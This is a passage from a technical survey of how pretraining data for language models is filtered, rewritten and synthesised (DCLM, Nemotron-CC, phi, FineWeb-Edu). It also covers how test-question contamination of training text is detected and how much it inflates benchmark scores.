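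On CORE, the new examples beat the best conventional set by 3.5 points, and a stricter threshold beat a looser one. The strictest threshold tested was 10 per cent, so an even stricter one might have done better at this short training length. The MMLU scores are less informative because most are close to the 25 per cent that guessing gives. The finished DCLM data scored 38.3 on MMLU, while a run with the same model size, token count, classifier and threshold scored 29.2, so other details of the set-up clearly affect MMLU a lot at this scale.

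Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of little use in picking good training text. Selecting text that resembled questions with clear answers did help, but the tests also consist of such questions. Nait Saada and colleagues later criticised this type of classifier for steering training text towards the tests. The best positive examples for a classifier also depend on the measure. In *Quality Classifier Comparison*, an experiment log from Marin, which develops language models in the open, adding more ExplainLikeImFive posts improved the performance of models with 1.4 billion parameters more than adding OpenHermes did. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, gave the best result on predicting text, with Wikipedia close behind.

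A filter that gives high scores to questions and answers may also give high scores to pages that contain copies of test questions. If it keeps 10 per cent of the web but nearly all such pages, the copies become almost ten times as common in the training text. In a 2026 paper on French and English data, Nathan Godey and colleagues found that neural quality filters do increase this contamination. Li and colleagues deleted MMLU and HellaSwag questions and answer options from the DCLM data and trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the rest. It scored 52.7 per cent on MMLU, against 51.8 without the deletion, and 78.4 on HellaSwag, against 77.9. Copied questions therefore do not seem to explain DCLM's scores on these two tests, though the search could have missed reworded ones.

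### The 7-billion-parameter model

The finished DCLM data set holds 1.6 per cent of the tokens in the pool. Rule-based filtering and the removal of duplicates took out most of the text, and the classifier then kept a tenth of the pages it scored. To test the data in a longer run, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens and compared it with other models of about the same size.

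| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | Open training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 1 trillion | 27.4 | yes |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8 | no |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | 2.1 trillion | 54.0 | yes |
| MAP-Neo 7B | 4.5 trillion | 57.1 | yes |
| Mistral 0.3 7B | unknown | 62.7 | no |
| DCLM 7B | 2.6 trillion | 63.7 | yes |
| Gemma 7B | 6 trillion | 64.3 | no |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 66.2 | no |
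| Phi-3 7B | unknown | 69.9 | no |
| Qwen 2 7B | unknown | 71.9 | no |

DCLM 7B beat MAP-Neo, the best earlier model with open training text, by 6.6 points with 40 per cent less compute. It came within 2.5 points of Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute. These results were not due to the filter alone, because the team also added code and mathematics to the web text and averaged the parameters of two versions of the final model. In the last stretch of training, 30 per cent of the tokens were mathematics.

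Li and colleagues' fixed-budget runs better isolate the effect of the data. With 7 billion parameters and about 280 billion training tokens, a model trained on DCLM scored 50.8 per cent on MMLU and one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3. With half as many tokens, the scores were 38.3 and 26.3. DCLM's lead of 12 to 13.5 points is larger than most gains from filtering, and NVIDIA's experiments later found a similar lead.

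### Too little text for long runs

Meta trained Llama 3.1 (2024) on 15 trillion tokens. A run of that length on DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens would show the model every page about four times. But Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Nemotron-CC* that about 80 per cent of both DCLM and FineWeb-Edu consists of near-duplicates, which leaves about 1 trillion distinct tokens in DCLM and 0.2 trillion in FineWeb-Edu, so a 15-trillion-token run on DCLM alone would repeat the average passage about 15 times.

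Su and colleagues cite Niklas Muennighoff and others, who found that repeated text brings much smaller gains after about four epochs. Developers still follow that result. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a project to train small models for phones and similar devices, drew on more than 15 trillion tokens from 194 sources and used no source for more than four epochs.

Long runs have also become common outside the largest companies. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) announced an open run on 18 trillion tokens, nearly five times the size of DCLM. Meanwhile, the supply of new web text grows slowly, and *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports that developers sometimes discard up to 99 per cent of what they collect.

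Whether a strict filter remains worthwhile over a long run depends partly on what the developer wants to measure. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate two benefits of careful data selection. It can get a model to the same level with less text (acceleration) or raise the level the model can finally reach (advancement). They show that selection can only bring acceleration unless the target text differs from the text the model would otherwise train on. To check for a difference before any filtering, they propose training a model on unselected text and comparing its loss on that text with its loss on the target text. By this reasoning, a filter for school knowledge could still help on MMLU after a long run, since exam questions are unlike most web pages, but it would help little with predicting web pages in general.

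### How Nemotron-CC keeps more text

Su and colleagues reduced waste at several points in the pipeline. They first compared text extraction tools on 13 Common Crawl snapshots, counting the tokens with a FineWeb-Edu classifier score of 3 or more. With the usual filtering rules applied, Trafilatura, the tool that the FineWeb team used, yielded 80 billion such tokens, and jusText yielded 104 billion. Dropping the rules raised the jusText count to 127 billion, so rules meant to remove junk had removed 18 per cent of the good text. The team therefore applied the rules only to pages that the classifiers had rated low.

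Nemotron-CC also combines three classifiers, because its team had found that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers each identified only about a tenth of the high-quality tokens. Two copy the FineWeb-Edu method, one using grades from a Mistral model and the other grades from NVIDIA's Nemotron-340B. The third is the DCLM classifier. For each classifier, the team ranked all pages and divided them into 20 equal groups numbered 0 to 19. A page's final score is its highest group number from any of the three, so it reaches the top group if any one classifier places it in the top 5 per cent.

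This rule makes a large difference because the classifiers often disagree. The top group would hold 5 per cent of the pages if they always agreed, and 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, if their scores were independent. It holds 12.6 per cent of the tokens, which is close to the share for independent scores, though token shares and page shares are not quite the same. The classifiers agree more about bad pages. Groups 0 to 6 hold 9.2 per cent of the tokens, about twice what independent scores would give.

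Su and colleagues then measured how useful each group was for training. They took 8-billion-parameter models that were 70 per cent of the way through pretraining and trained them on another 50 billion tokens, with 34 per cent of the text from the group under test. They sorted the 20 groups into five quality levels by the models' average score on nine benchmarks. The labels are therefore based on training results, but they depend on those nine benchmarks.

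Their last step was to have Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, rewrite some of the pages:

- It turned 403 billion tokens of low-scoring text into 336 billion in the style of Wikipedia, in order to remove noise and errors while keeping the useful information.
- It turned 451 billion tokens of high-scoring text into about 1.5 trillion, as Wikipedia-style articles, shorter summaries, lists of facts and sets of questions with answers.

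Rewriting poor pages is meant to rescue text that a filter would throw away, while rewriting good pages is meant to produce more training tokens without repeating the same sentences. The model works only from the page it is given, whereas the synthetic textbooks in the phi project came from a model's own knowledge. Rewriting can still introduce mistakes, and the clean-up steps that Su and colleagues list deal mainly with form, such as incomplete answers, stray formatting and outputs shorter than 50 tokens. Newer pipelines check more. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mid-training pipeline in which a verifier scores each generated or rewritten text against its source. The system then accepts the text, sends it back for a limited number of repairs, or drops it.

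Nemotron-CC contains 4.4 trillion tokens of original text, with near-duplicates removed across all snapshots, and 1.9 trillion tokens of rewritten text. The team also released a smaller high-quality version, Nemotron-CC-HQ, with 0.6 trillion original tokens and 0.5 trillion tokens of questions and answers.

### Results at 1 trillion and 15 trillion tokens

Su and colleagues compared the data sets by training 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. Every model got 73 per cent of its text from the data set being tested and 27 per cent from the same mix of code, papers, books, patents and Wikipedia. The table gives accuracy in per cent. ARC-Challenge is the harder part of ARC, and CommonsenseQA is a five-choice test of everyday knowledge.

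| Data set | Distinct original tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | HellaSwag | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.2 trillion | 42.9 | 48.0 | 30.0 | 70.7 | 53.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu, threshold 2 | 1.1 trillion | 42.4 | 44.7 | 25.5 | 75.4 | 53.2 |
| DCLM | 1.0 trillion | 53.4 | 47.0 | 44.1 | 76.3 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.4 trillion | 53.0 | 50.7 | 47.7 | 75.9 | 57.8 |
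| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 0.6 trillion | 59.0 | 52.9 | 55.8 | 76.6 | 60.1 |

The high-quality version beat DCLM by 5.6 points on MMLU. With some 14,000 test questions, the standard error of an MMLU score is about 0.4 points, so the gain is much too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. The full data set scored about the same as DCLM while containing more than four times as much distinct original text. The two FineWeb-Edu rows show the effect of filtering more strictly with a single classifier. The stricter version scores 3.3 points higher on ARC-Challenge and 4.7 points lower on HellaSwag, and the ten-test averages are equal.

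The 5.6-point gain measures more than the effect of the filter, because Mistral NeMo wrote nearly half of the text in the high-quality version. Some of that text consists of multiple-choice questions with lettered options, such as one about what flossing prevents. MMLU normally uses the same format, and Gu and colleagues found that models score at chance on such questions early in training. Practice with lettered questions may therefore account for part of the gain.

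The gap between DCLM and FineWeb-Edu also suggests that familiarity with the test format matters. The two are almost level on ARC-Challenge, but DCLM leads by 10.5 points on MMLU and by 14.1 on CommonsenseQA. The test software that Su and colleagues used normally presents MMLU and CommonsenseQA with lettered options and ARC without them. DCLM favours question-and-answer text, which would help most on the lettered tests. However, Nemotron-CC-HQ also beat DCLM by 5.9 points on ARC-Challenge, so familiarity with the format cannot be the whole explanation.

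For the long training run, NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, of which 7.2 trillion came from a weighted version of Nemotron-CC. Llama 3.1 8B, the comparison model, had the same number of parameters and training tokens. The NVIDIA model scored 70.3 on MMLU against Llama's 65.3, and 58.1 on ARC-Challenge against 55.0. Its average across the ten tests was only half a point higher, 64.7 to 64.2, and it scored slightly lower than Llama on six of them.

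This second result is weaker evidence about filtering than the first. Compute was about equal, but the rest of the training text and the recipe also differed. The result also doesn't test the main argument for a larger data set, because the comparison is with Meta's model and not with one trained for 15 trillion tokens on DCLM, which would have shown how much repeating DCLM's text hurts performance. The run does show that a developer can train for 15 trillion tokens on this data and get a model at least as good as Meta's on these tests.

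### A language model as the filter

Nemotron-CC still uses a conventional extraction tool and small classifiers. Liang (2026), in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, replaces both with a large language model that follows a written specification of useful training data. The model receives a web page's raw code and either turns it into clean training text or rejects the page. A developer who wants different data can edit the specification instead of collecting new examples and training another classifier.

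From the same Common Crawl pages, this method produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as DCLM's and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Liang trained models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted text from two evaluation collections, in bits per byte (lower is better). The models trained on the new data scored up to 12.9 per cent lower than those trained on DCLM or Nemotron-CC.

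Bits per byte is the loss on another scale:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts the natural logarithm into bits, and dividing by the length of the text in bytes makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently. For example, a model with a loss of 2.0 per token and tokens averaging 4 bytes needs 2.0 / (0.693 × 4), or 0.72, bits per byte. A cut of 12.9 per cent brings this to 0.63 and raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token from 13.5 to 17.5 per cent.

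This is a large improvement in prediction, but it does not imply a higher MMLU score. FineWeb-Edu raised MMLU while it made predictions of ordinary web text worse, and a data set could also improve those predictions while lowering MMLU. A broad data set has an advantage on a broad collection of text, whereas DCLM and Nemotron-CC chose their filters by scores on question-answering tests. The amount of text may also explain part of the gain, since a model that trains on DCLM's selection from a fixed set of pages runs out of fresh text 13.5 times sooner.

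Running a large model over every page of the web would cost too much, so Liang trained three small models to imitate it: a fastText classifier and two neural networks with 26 million and 68 million parameters. Run in sequence, they make the same decision as the large model to keep or reject a page in 94.6 per cent of cases. Models trained on the pages they kept made even better predictions, with 5.3 to 9.1 per cent fewer bits per byte than the best earlier result for the two larger model sizes. Liang used the three small models to build Atlantic-CC, whose 17.1 trillion tokens are enough for a training run as long as Llama 3.1's without repeating a page.

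*ReScraper* (2026) describes a similar system that uses one small language model throughout. The model receives all the visible text of a page, including menus and footers, with every line numbered. It strips the menus, then either keeps the text, edits it, deletes the page or writes a new version. When keeping or editing, it can only remove numbered lines or strings, so it cannot reword what remains. Only the rewriting option risks inventing content. This is a sensible compromise between a filter, which must keep or discard a whole page, and the wholesale rewriting in Nemotron-CC.

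### Adding books, encyclopedias and PDFs

Developers have long mixed web pages with sources considered reliable, such as Wikipedia and books. Li and colleagues tested this practice with 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on a fixed number of tokens. They replaced a third of the web text with a mixture of Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and computer code, in the proportions Meta used for the first Llama. The mixture raised the CORE score from 23.7 to 25.9 for the loosely filtered C4 and from 25.1 to 26.5 for RefinedWeb, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 for DCLM.

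The likely reason is the quality of the web text that the mixture replaced. An encyclopedia is better training text than poor web pages, but when a classifier has already picked out clear explanations, the mixture replaces text that is more useful for these tests. However, Li and colleagues tested only one set of proportions, and the tests mostly measure language understanding, so they reflect little of the benefit of the code in the mixture. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models are weaker at code and mathematics, and they added both to the training data for the 7-billion-parameter model.

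PDFs are another source of knowledge-rich text. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) presents more than 3 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages, taken entirely from PDFs in Common Crawl. PDFs make up only about 0.6 per cent of the crawl, but many are long reports, government papers and manuals, which take more effort to write than a typical web page. Developers had mostly ignored them because they are hard to process. Common Crawl also cut off files at 1 megabyte until 2025, which left 25.6 per cent of the PDFs in one 2023 snapshot incomplete, compared with 2 per cent of web pages. The team tried to re-download 303 million such files and recovered 137 million usable ones.

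A PDF also stores instructions for drawing a page, with no reliable record of paragraphs, columns or reading order. The team used a program that needs fairly little compute on files with readable text, and a model that reads page images and needs more compute on scanned files. It trained a small classifier to decide which method each file needed. It chose between several extraction programs by training small models on the output of each.

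One of these experiments shows how benchmarks can influence which data is kept. Models scored highest when the team removed all tables from the PDFs. But only two of the tests required understanding tables, so the team suspected that the result reflected the tests. They kept the tables and cleaned up the broken ones.

Some developers have replaced the cut-off with weights that guide how often the model sees each kind of text. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the Marin team started from 152 open data sets with 25.25 trillion tokens, removed duplicates and text that matched test questions, and sorted the rest into 200 groups, by 40 topics and five levels of quality. The team ran about 1,000 small training experiments with different mixtures and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark scores from the share of each group. It used the result to guide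 the weights for the full run. Good pages can appear many times and mediocre ones less often, so a page near the threshold doesn't have to be either kept or discarded. Held argues that low-quality text still has some value because much of the text models are given in use is messy. However, the weights come from benchmark scores, so they will undervalue messy text if the benchmarks do not test for it.

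## The phi models: synthetic textbooks and leaked test questions

Quality filters select from existing pages. In 2023 a team at Microsoft Research went further by having a language model write textbooks and exercises, then training a much smaller model on them. The phi models matched the scores of models many times their size, which Microsoft attributed to the data. Other researchers suspected that the training text contained the test questions or close variants.

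### phi-1: a small model for Python

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, describe phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that writes short Python functions. They trained it on three kinds of text:

- **Filtered code.** They started with 35 billion tokens of Python from public repositories and the question site Stack Overflow. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples for their educational value to a beginner, and a small classifier trained on those ratings picked out 6 billion tokens.
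- **Textbooks.** GPT-3.5 wrote just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks. A model that gets the same request many times tends to produce nearly the same text, so the team varied the topic and the intended reader.
- **Exercises.** GPT-3.5 also wrote about 880,000 exercises with solutions, 180 million tokens in all. Each one gives a function's name and a description of what it should do, and the solution fills in the code.

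The team pretrained phi-1 on the filtered code and textbooks for about eight epochs, or 50 billion tokens, and kept the exercises for fine-tuning. The table compares phi-1 with other models on HumanEval, a test of short Python tasks.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens in the data set | HumanEval (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Mono | 16.1 billion | 577 billion | 29.3 |
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | 1 trillion | 33.6 |
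| PaLM-Coder | 540 billion | 780 billion | 35.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | unknown | 47 |
| phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 7 billion | 50.6 |
| WizardCoder | 16 billion | 1 trillion | 57.3 |
| GPT-4 | unknown | unknown | 67 |

By the standard formula, pretraining phi-1 took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and StarCoder took more than 200 times as much. (This leaves out the compute that GPT-3.5 used to write the text.)

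The team's ablation on a smaller model, with 350 million parameters, measured the effect of each of the three kinds of data. Trained on unfiltered code, the model stopped improving at 12.2 per cent, even after 200 billion tokens. Filtered code raised the score to 17.7 per cent with less than half as much training, and adding the textbooks raised it to 20.1 per cent. Fine-tuning on the exercises then raised it to 45 per cent. The exercises similarly raised the full-size model's score from 29 to 50.6 per cent.

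The textbooks contributed least to the improvement on HumanEval, despite the paper's title. The benchmark has only 164 problems, so the 2.4-point gain from the textbooks amounts to four more problems solved, which could easily be chance. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on exercises in the same format as the test. Gunasekar and colleagues argue that the exercises did more than teach the format, since the fine-tuned model also became better at using graphics libraries that the exercises did not cover.

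### phi-1.5 and phi-4: from Python to general knowledge

Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to general knowledge in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*. They chose 20,000 topics, such as science and daily activities, and had a model write about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like material on them. They trained phi-1.5 on 150 billion tokens, counting repeats, with 80 per cent from this material and the rest from phi-1's data. They also trained a model of the same design on only filtered web pages and code, and another on a mixture of all these sources.

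| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages and code only | 30.9 | 47.8 | under 3 | 17.2 |
| phi-1.5 (mostly synthetic) | 37.6 | 47.6 | 40.2 | 34.1 |
| Mixture of both | 37.9 | 48.4 | 44.6 | 41.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.3 | 57.1 | 14.6 | 12.8 |

The three small models share a design, so the 37-point gain on GSM8K must come mainly from the training text. As with FineWeb-Edu, the gain does not extend to HellaSwag. The comparison with Llama 2 is less fair because the phi models answered GSM8K by writing short programs, which leaves the arithmetic to the computer, and Llama 2 apparently did not.

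By the end of 2024, Microsoft had scaled the approach up to phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gives the pretraining mix as 40 per cent synthetic text, 15 per cent rewritten web pages, 15 per cent filtered web pages, 20 per cent code (some of it synthetic) and 10 per cent sources such as books and academic papers.

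Most of the synthetic text started from a real passage in a web page, book or code repository. In one method, a model looked for a chain of reasoning in the passage and turned its steps into questions and answers. In another, a model wrote an exercise, criticised it against a list of requirements and revised it, often because it was too easy. The team also collected questions from websites and had a model answer each one several times. They dropped questions whose answers all agreed, which were probably too easy, and questions whose answers were entirely inconsistent, which were probably too hard or ambiguous. They checked synthetic code by running it.

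Abdin and colleagues argue that synthetic text is easier to learn from. A person's written solution may open with the final answer, which a model cannot work out at that point, whereas a language model writes each token based on those before it. They also found that synthetic text remains useful when repeated many times. In runs of equal length, 12 epochs of synthetic text gave higher MMLU scores than 4 epochs plus fresh web pages. Phi-4 itself was trained on its synthetic text for almost 14 epochs, well beyond the four that other developers treat as a limit.

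The best evidence for the effect of the synthetic data is a comparison of models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 1 trillion tokens. The team kept a quarter of the training mix constant and varied the rest. Filling the rest with synthetic text, instead of equal parts synthetic text, web pages and rewritten pages, raised scores by 6.6 points on MMLU and 9.4 on MATH, but lowered them by 4.9 on HumanEval and 6.3 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

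The finished phi-4 did very well for its size. The last column of the table shows scores on PhiBench, a private test for which Microsoft's team wrote new questions.

| Model | Parameters | MMLU | MATH | PhiBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-3 | 14 billion | 77.9 | 44.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 79.9 | 75.6 | 49.8 |
| phi-4 | 14 billion | 84.8 | 80.4 | 56.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 86.3 | 66.3 | 57.1 |
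| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 85.3 | 80.0 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | unknown | 88.1 | 74.6 | 72.4 |

Llama's MATH score is probably too low, since Meta reports 77 and the grading program is strict about format. Pretraining explains only part of phi-4's lead over phi-3. The finished models differ by 35.8 points on MATH, but the base models by only 8.9. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from fine-tuning and later training, though the split is rough because the two comparisons used different test set-ups. Microsoft later reused the synthetic text in a smaller model and raised the share of reasoning data again, according to *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025).

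### How test questions get into training text

Contamination takes several forms. In direct leakage, the training text contains exact copies of test questions, often with their answers. In paraphrased leakage, the questions are reworded or translated. A developer can also produce training text that resembles a test in topic, format and difficulty without containing any of its questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchleaking" only for test questions that enter the training data and calls optimising towards a test "benchmaxxing".

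All three suspicions apply to the phi models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have memorised benchmark questions and copied or paraphrased them when asked to write exercises. The phi-1 exercises also have the same form as HumanEval's problems. As with FineWeb-Edu's school material, learning from exercises like these is legitimate, but it makes the benchmark score a poor guide to ability on other kinds of problem.

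### Matching 13-word sequences

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training text for sequences of words that also appear in a test. Thirteen words is a common length. *MixtureVitae* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. Convert all the test questions to lower case and remove very common words.
2. List every run of 13 consecutive words, leaving out stock phrases such as exam instructions.
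3. Remove runs that also appear in the benchmark's own practice questions, which developers may train on.
4. Search the training text for the remaining runs.

In 2026 the Marin team applied exact 13-word matching to its whole collection of open data and deleted every document with a match. Held reports that this removed 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.05 per cent of the collection. Held also warns that a file labelled as training data sometimes contains a benchmark's test questions.

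Matching runs of words catches some altered questions. Abdin and colleagues give an example from a public set of word problems. The average weight of a rowing crew rises when a new man replaces one of its members. The training version asks for the number of oarsmen, while the test version gives that number and asks for the new man's weight. Phi-4's filter removed the training version because the two share a run of 13 words.

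The method fails when the wording changes, because a single different word breaks every run that includes it. A 40-word question contains 28 runs of 13 words, and changing just the 13th, 26th and 39th words breaks all of them. A translation shares no runs. Searching for shorter runs catches more copies but also flags more unrelated text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, reports a search for 8-word runs and still warns that it would miss paraphrased or translated questions. Even 13-word runs can produce false matches. When Gunasekar and colleagues checked the phi-1 exercises, they found four HumanEval problems with a 13-word match, and all four were false alarms. One was a shared definition of how often a number appears in a list.

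Some developers now search their training data for examples similar to benchmark questions and have a language model judge each candidate. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that this method removed 20,671 examples, or 0.09 per cent, from NVIDIA's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data. The removed examples matched 6 per cent of the questions in 30 benchmarks. NVIDIA did not apply the method to the pretraining text, where the search would take far more compute.

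### GSM1k: a fresh copy of GSM8K

A new test with the same kind of questions shows whether a model's score depends on having seen the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built such a test at Scale AI, a data company, and described it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write new word problems in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. Reviewers checked each problem, and someone else solved it without seeing the intended answer. The team discarded problems on which the two answers differed, then selected 1,205 with answers similar in size to GSM8K's.

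The GSM1k team took care to match the difficulty of GSM8K. When 19 annotators tried to spot the one GSM1k problem among five, they succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent from guessing. Given 15 minutes for each set, another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new test may be slightly easier. The team kept the problems private at first, promising to publish them by June 2025.

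The table shows each model's accuracy and its percentage-point drop from GSM8K to GSM1k, calculated from unrounded scores. The last column gives the drop when the team used a prompt with different example problems.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 32.4 | 27.4 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Phi-3 mini | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
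| Phi-3 medium | 87.4 | 85.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Yi 6B Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.8 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

The drop for any one model has a standard error of up to 2 points and depends on the prompt. But almost every release and size of the phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, which is hard to attribute to chance. The strongest models of the time showed almost no drop.

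GSM1k also shows that memorisation explains only a small part of the phi scores. phi-2 scored 50.4 per cent on the benchmark's problems, which it cannot have seen. That is almost nine-tenths of its GSM8k score and close to the 54.4 per cent of Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

The cause of the drop is less clear. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability, a sign that they had seen it, tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest. One of the models with the largest drops gave the text a low probability, and the Llemma models, whose developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also collect training data similar to the benchmark or choose the version of a model that scores best on it.

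GSM1k is a weak test for the effect of training text that merely resembles a benchmark. Its problems were written to imitate GSM8K's, so a model trained on thousands of similar problems would do well on both.

### Microsoft's replies

Gunasekar and colleagues expected the objection and checked for near copies that word matching would miss. They compared the structure and meaning of each exercise's code with the HumanEval solutions. By their strictest definition, 71 of the 164 problems had a close match among the exercises. phi-1 solved 81.7 per cent of these and 26.9 per cent of the other 93. StarCoder, given a prompt that improved its score, solved 57.7 per cent and 29.0 per cent. phi-1's lead therefore came entirely from problems that resembled its exercises.

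The researchers then removed the exercises similar to the test questions and trained the model again. Even after they removed 354,000 exercises, 40 per cent of the total, phi-1 scored 45.1 per cent, against 41.5 for StarCoder. Its lead shrank from 15 problems to 6, but phi-1 was still at least level with StarCoder at less than a tenth of the size.

Another group at Microsoft, who had not seen the exercises, wrote 50 unusual programming problems, and GPT-4 graded the answers. phi-1 scored 52 per cent and StarCoder 51. Gunasekar and colleagues call phi-1's score significantly higher, but a 1-point difference on 50 problems is too small to separate the models, and phi-1's lead on HumanEval was 17 points. The result supports a narrower claim, that better data let phi-1 match a model trained with 200 times the compute.

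For phi-4, Abdin and colleagues searched the training text for runs of 13 words and 7 words that matched any of 20 benchmarks. They acknowledge that such methods miss rephrased questions, so they also tested phi-4 on the November 2024 American Mathematics Competitions, which took place after they had collected all the training data. Each of their three final candidate models averaged over 89 points out of 150, and phi-4 beat much larger models. This makes it unlikely that leaked questions explain its MATH score. But MATH also consists of competition problems, so the result doesn't show how well phi-4 handles other kinds of problems.

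phi-4's results on PhiBench, which covers a wider range of skills, suggest that the public tests overstated its ability. The model beats GPT-4o by 5.8 points on MATH but trails it by 16.2 on PhiBench, where it also scores slightly below Llama 3.3 70B. phi-4 still scores 12.3 points higher than phi-3 on PhiBench, so the progress was real, but that gain may be overstated because Microsoft used PhiBench to guide decisions about the data mix.

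### How much contamination inflates scores

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that a search for the text of 513 MMLU questions flagged 13.8 per cent as contaminated, and estimates that contamination raised scores by 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the subject area. In a separate test, six models scored 7.0 points lower on average when 100 questions were reworded to refer to things indirectly, though some of that drop may reflect harder wording. A third method, which tested whether models could reconstruct the questions, flagged 72.5 per cent, so the share of contaminated questions remains very uncertain.

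*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four base models some solved examples and a question from the GSM8K test, then let them keep writing past the answer. Some models went on to write out other questions from the test. Across all its runs, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 80.1 per cent of the test questions with their answers, while the other three models reproduced 0.8 to 5.1 per cent. Giving no credit for the reproduced questions lowered ERNIE's score from 91.21 to 17.21 per cent.

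The fall exaggerates the effect of leakage, because reproduced questions are marked wrong even if the model could have solved them unaided. ERNIE's remaining 17.21 points come from the 19.9 per cent of questions that it did not reproduce, so it answered about 86 per cent of those correctly. If it had never seen those questions, leakage raised its GSM8K score by only about 5 points. The true figure could be higher, since a model can memorise a question without reciting it. On MMLU, ERNIE reproduced 6.9 per cent of the questions, so leakage of those questions added at most 6.9 points.

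A few stray copies of a test in the training data may matter little. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test. Scores barely moved with 10 copies or fewer and jumped at around 100, when the copies made up about 2 per cent of the largest model's training text. The gain disappeared when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, and further training on fresh text weakened it. However, models this small cannot solve competition problems, and a larger one might learn something general from leaked solutions.

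A 3-to-5-point inflation of MMLU scores would be as large as many of the gains that developers credit to quality filters. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) tests whether contamination explains such gains. The researchers deleted every document in a DCLM collection that shared 13 consecutive words with a test, 0.13 per cent of the total, then reapplied their filters and retrained models with 1.34 billion parameters. They conclude that contamination does not explain why their filter beat a random selection of pages, although their search, too, would have missed paraphrases.

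## Mathematical web pages: from DeepSeekMath to Nemotron-CC-Math

The phi models learned much of their mathematics from exercises written by another model, but other developers have collected mathematics that people had put on the web. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) continued pretraining PaLM, Google's general-purpose model, on 17.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and 21 billion tokens of research papers, and called the result Minerva. The 62-billion-parameter version scored 27.6 per cent on MATH, against 4.4 for PaLM, and 52.4 on GSM8K, against 33.0.

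Google released neither Minerva nor its training text. Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues (2023) built an open substitute for the text, *OpenWebMath*, from Common Crawl. It contains 14.7 billion tokens from 6.3 million pages. Most of the text comes from question-and-answer forums, and the Stack Exchange network supplies 18 per cent of the pages.

The OpenWebMath paper tests its dataset by training small models, with 1.4 billion parameters each, from scratch. The model trained on OpenWebMath answered 5.6 per cent of MATH's easiest algebra questions correctly. A model trained on the same number of tokens from The Pile scored 2.8 per cent, and one trained on 300 billion tokens of The Pile scored 3.9. These percentages fit a test of 178 questions, so the models solved 10, 5 and 7 of them respectively. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, the model trained longer on The Pile scored 21.8 per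 cent and the OpenWebMath model 16.7. The stronger evidence for OpenWebMath is that its model predicted the text of MATH better than the longer-trained model in all seven subject areas, with a twentieth as many training tokens.

### DeepSeekMath's collection loop

The Chinese company DeepSeek used OpenWebMath as the starting point for a much larger collection. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, describe a loop that starts from 40 billion web pages, after the removal of duplicates:

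1. Train a fastText classifier, the same simple type that DCLM uses, on 500,000 OpenWebMath pages as positive examples and 500,000 random web pages as negative ones.
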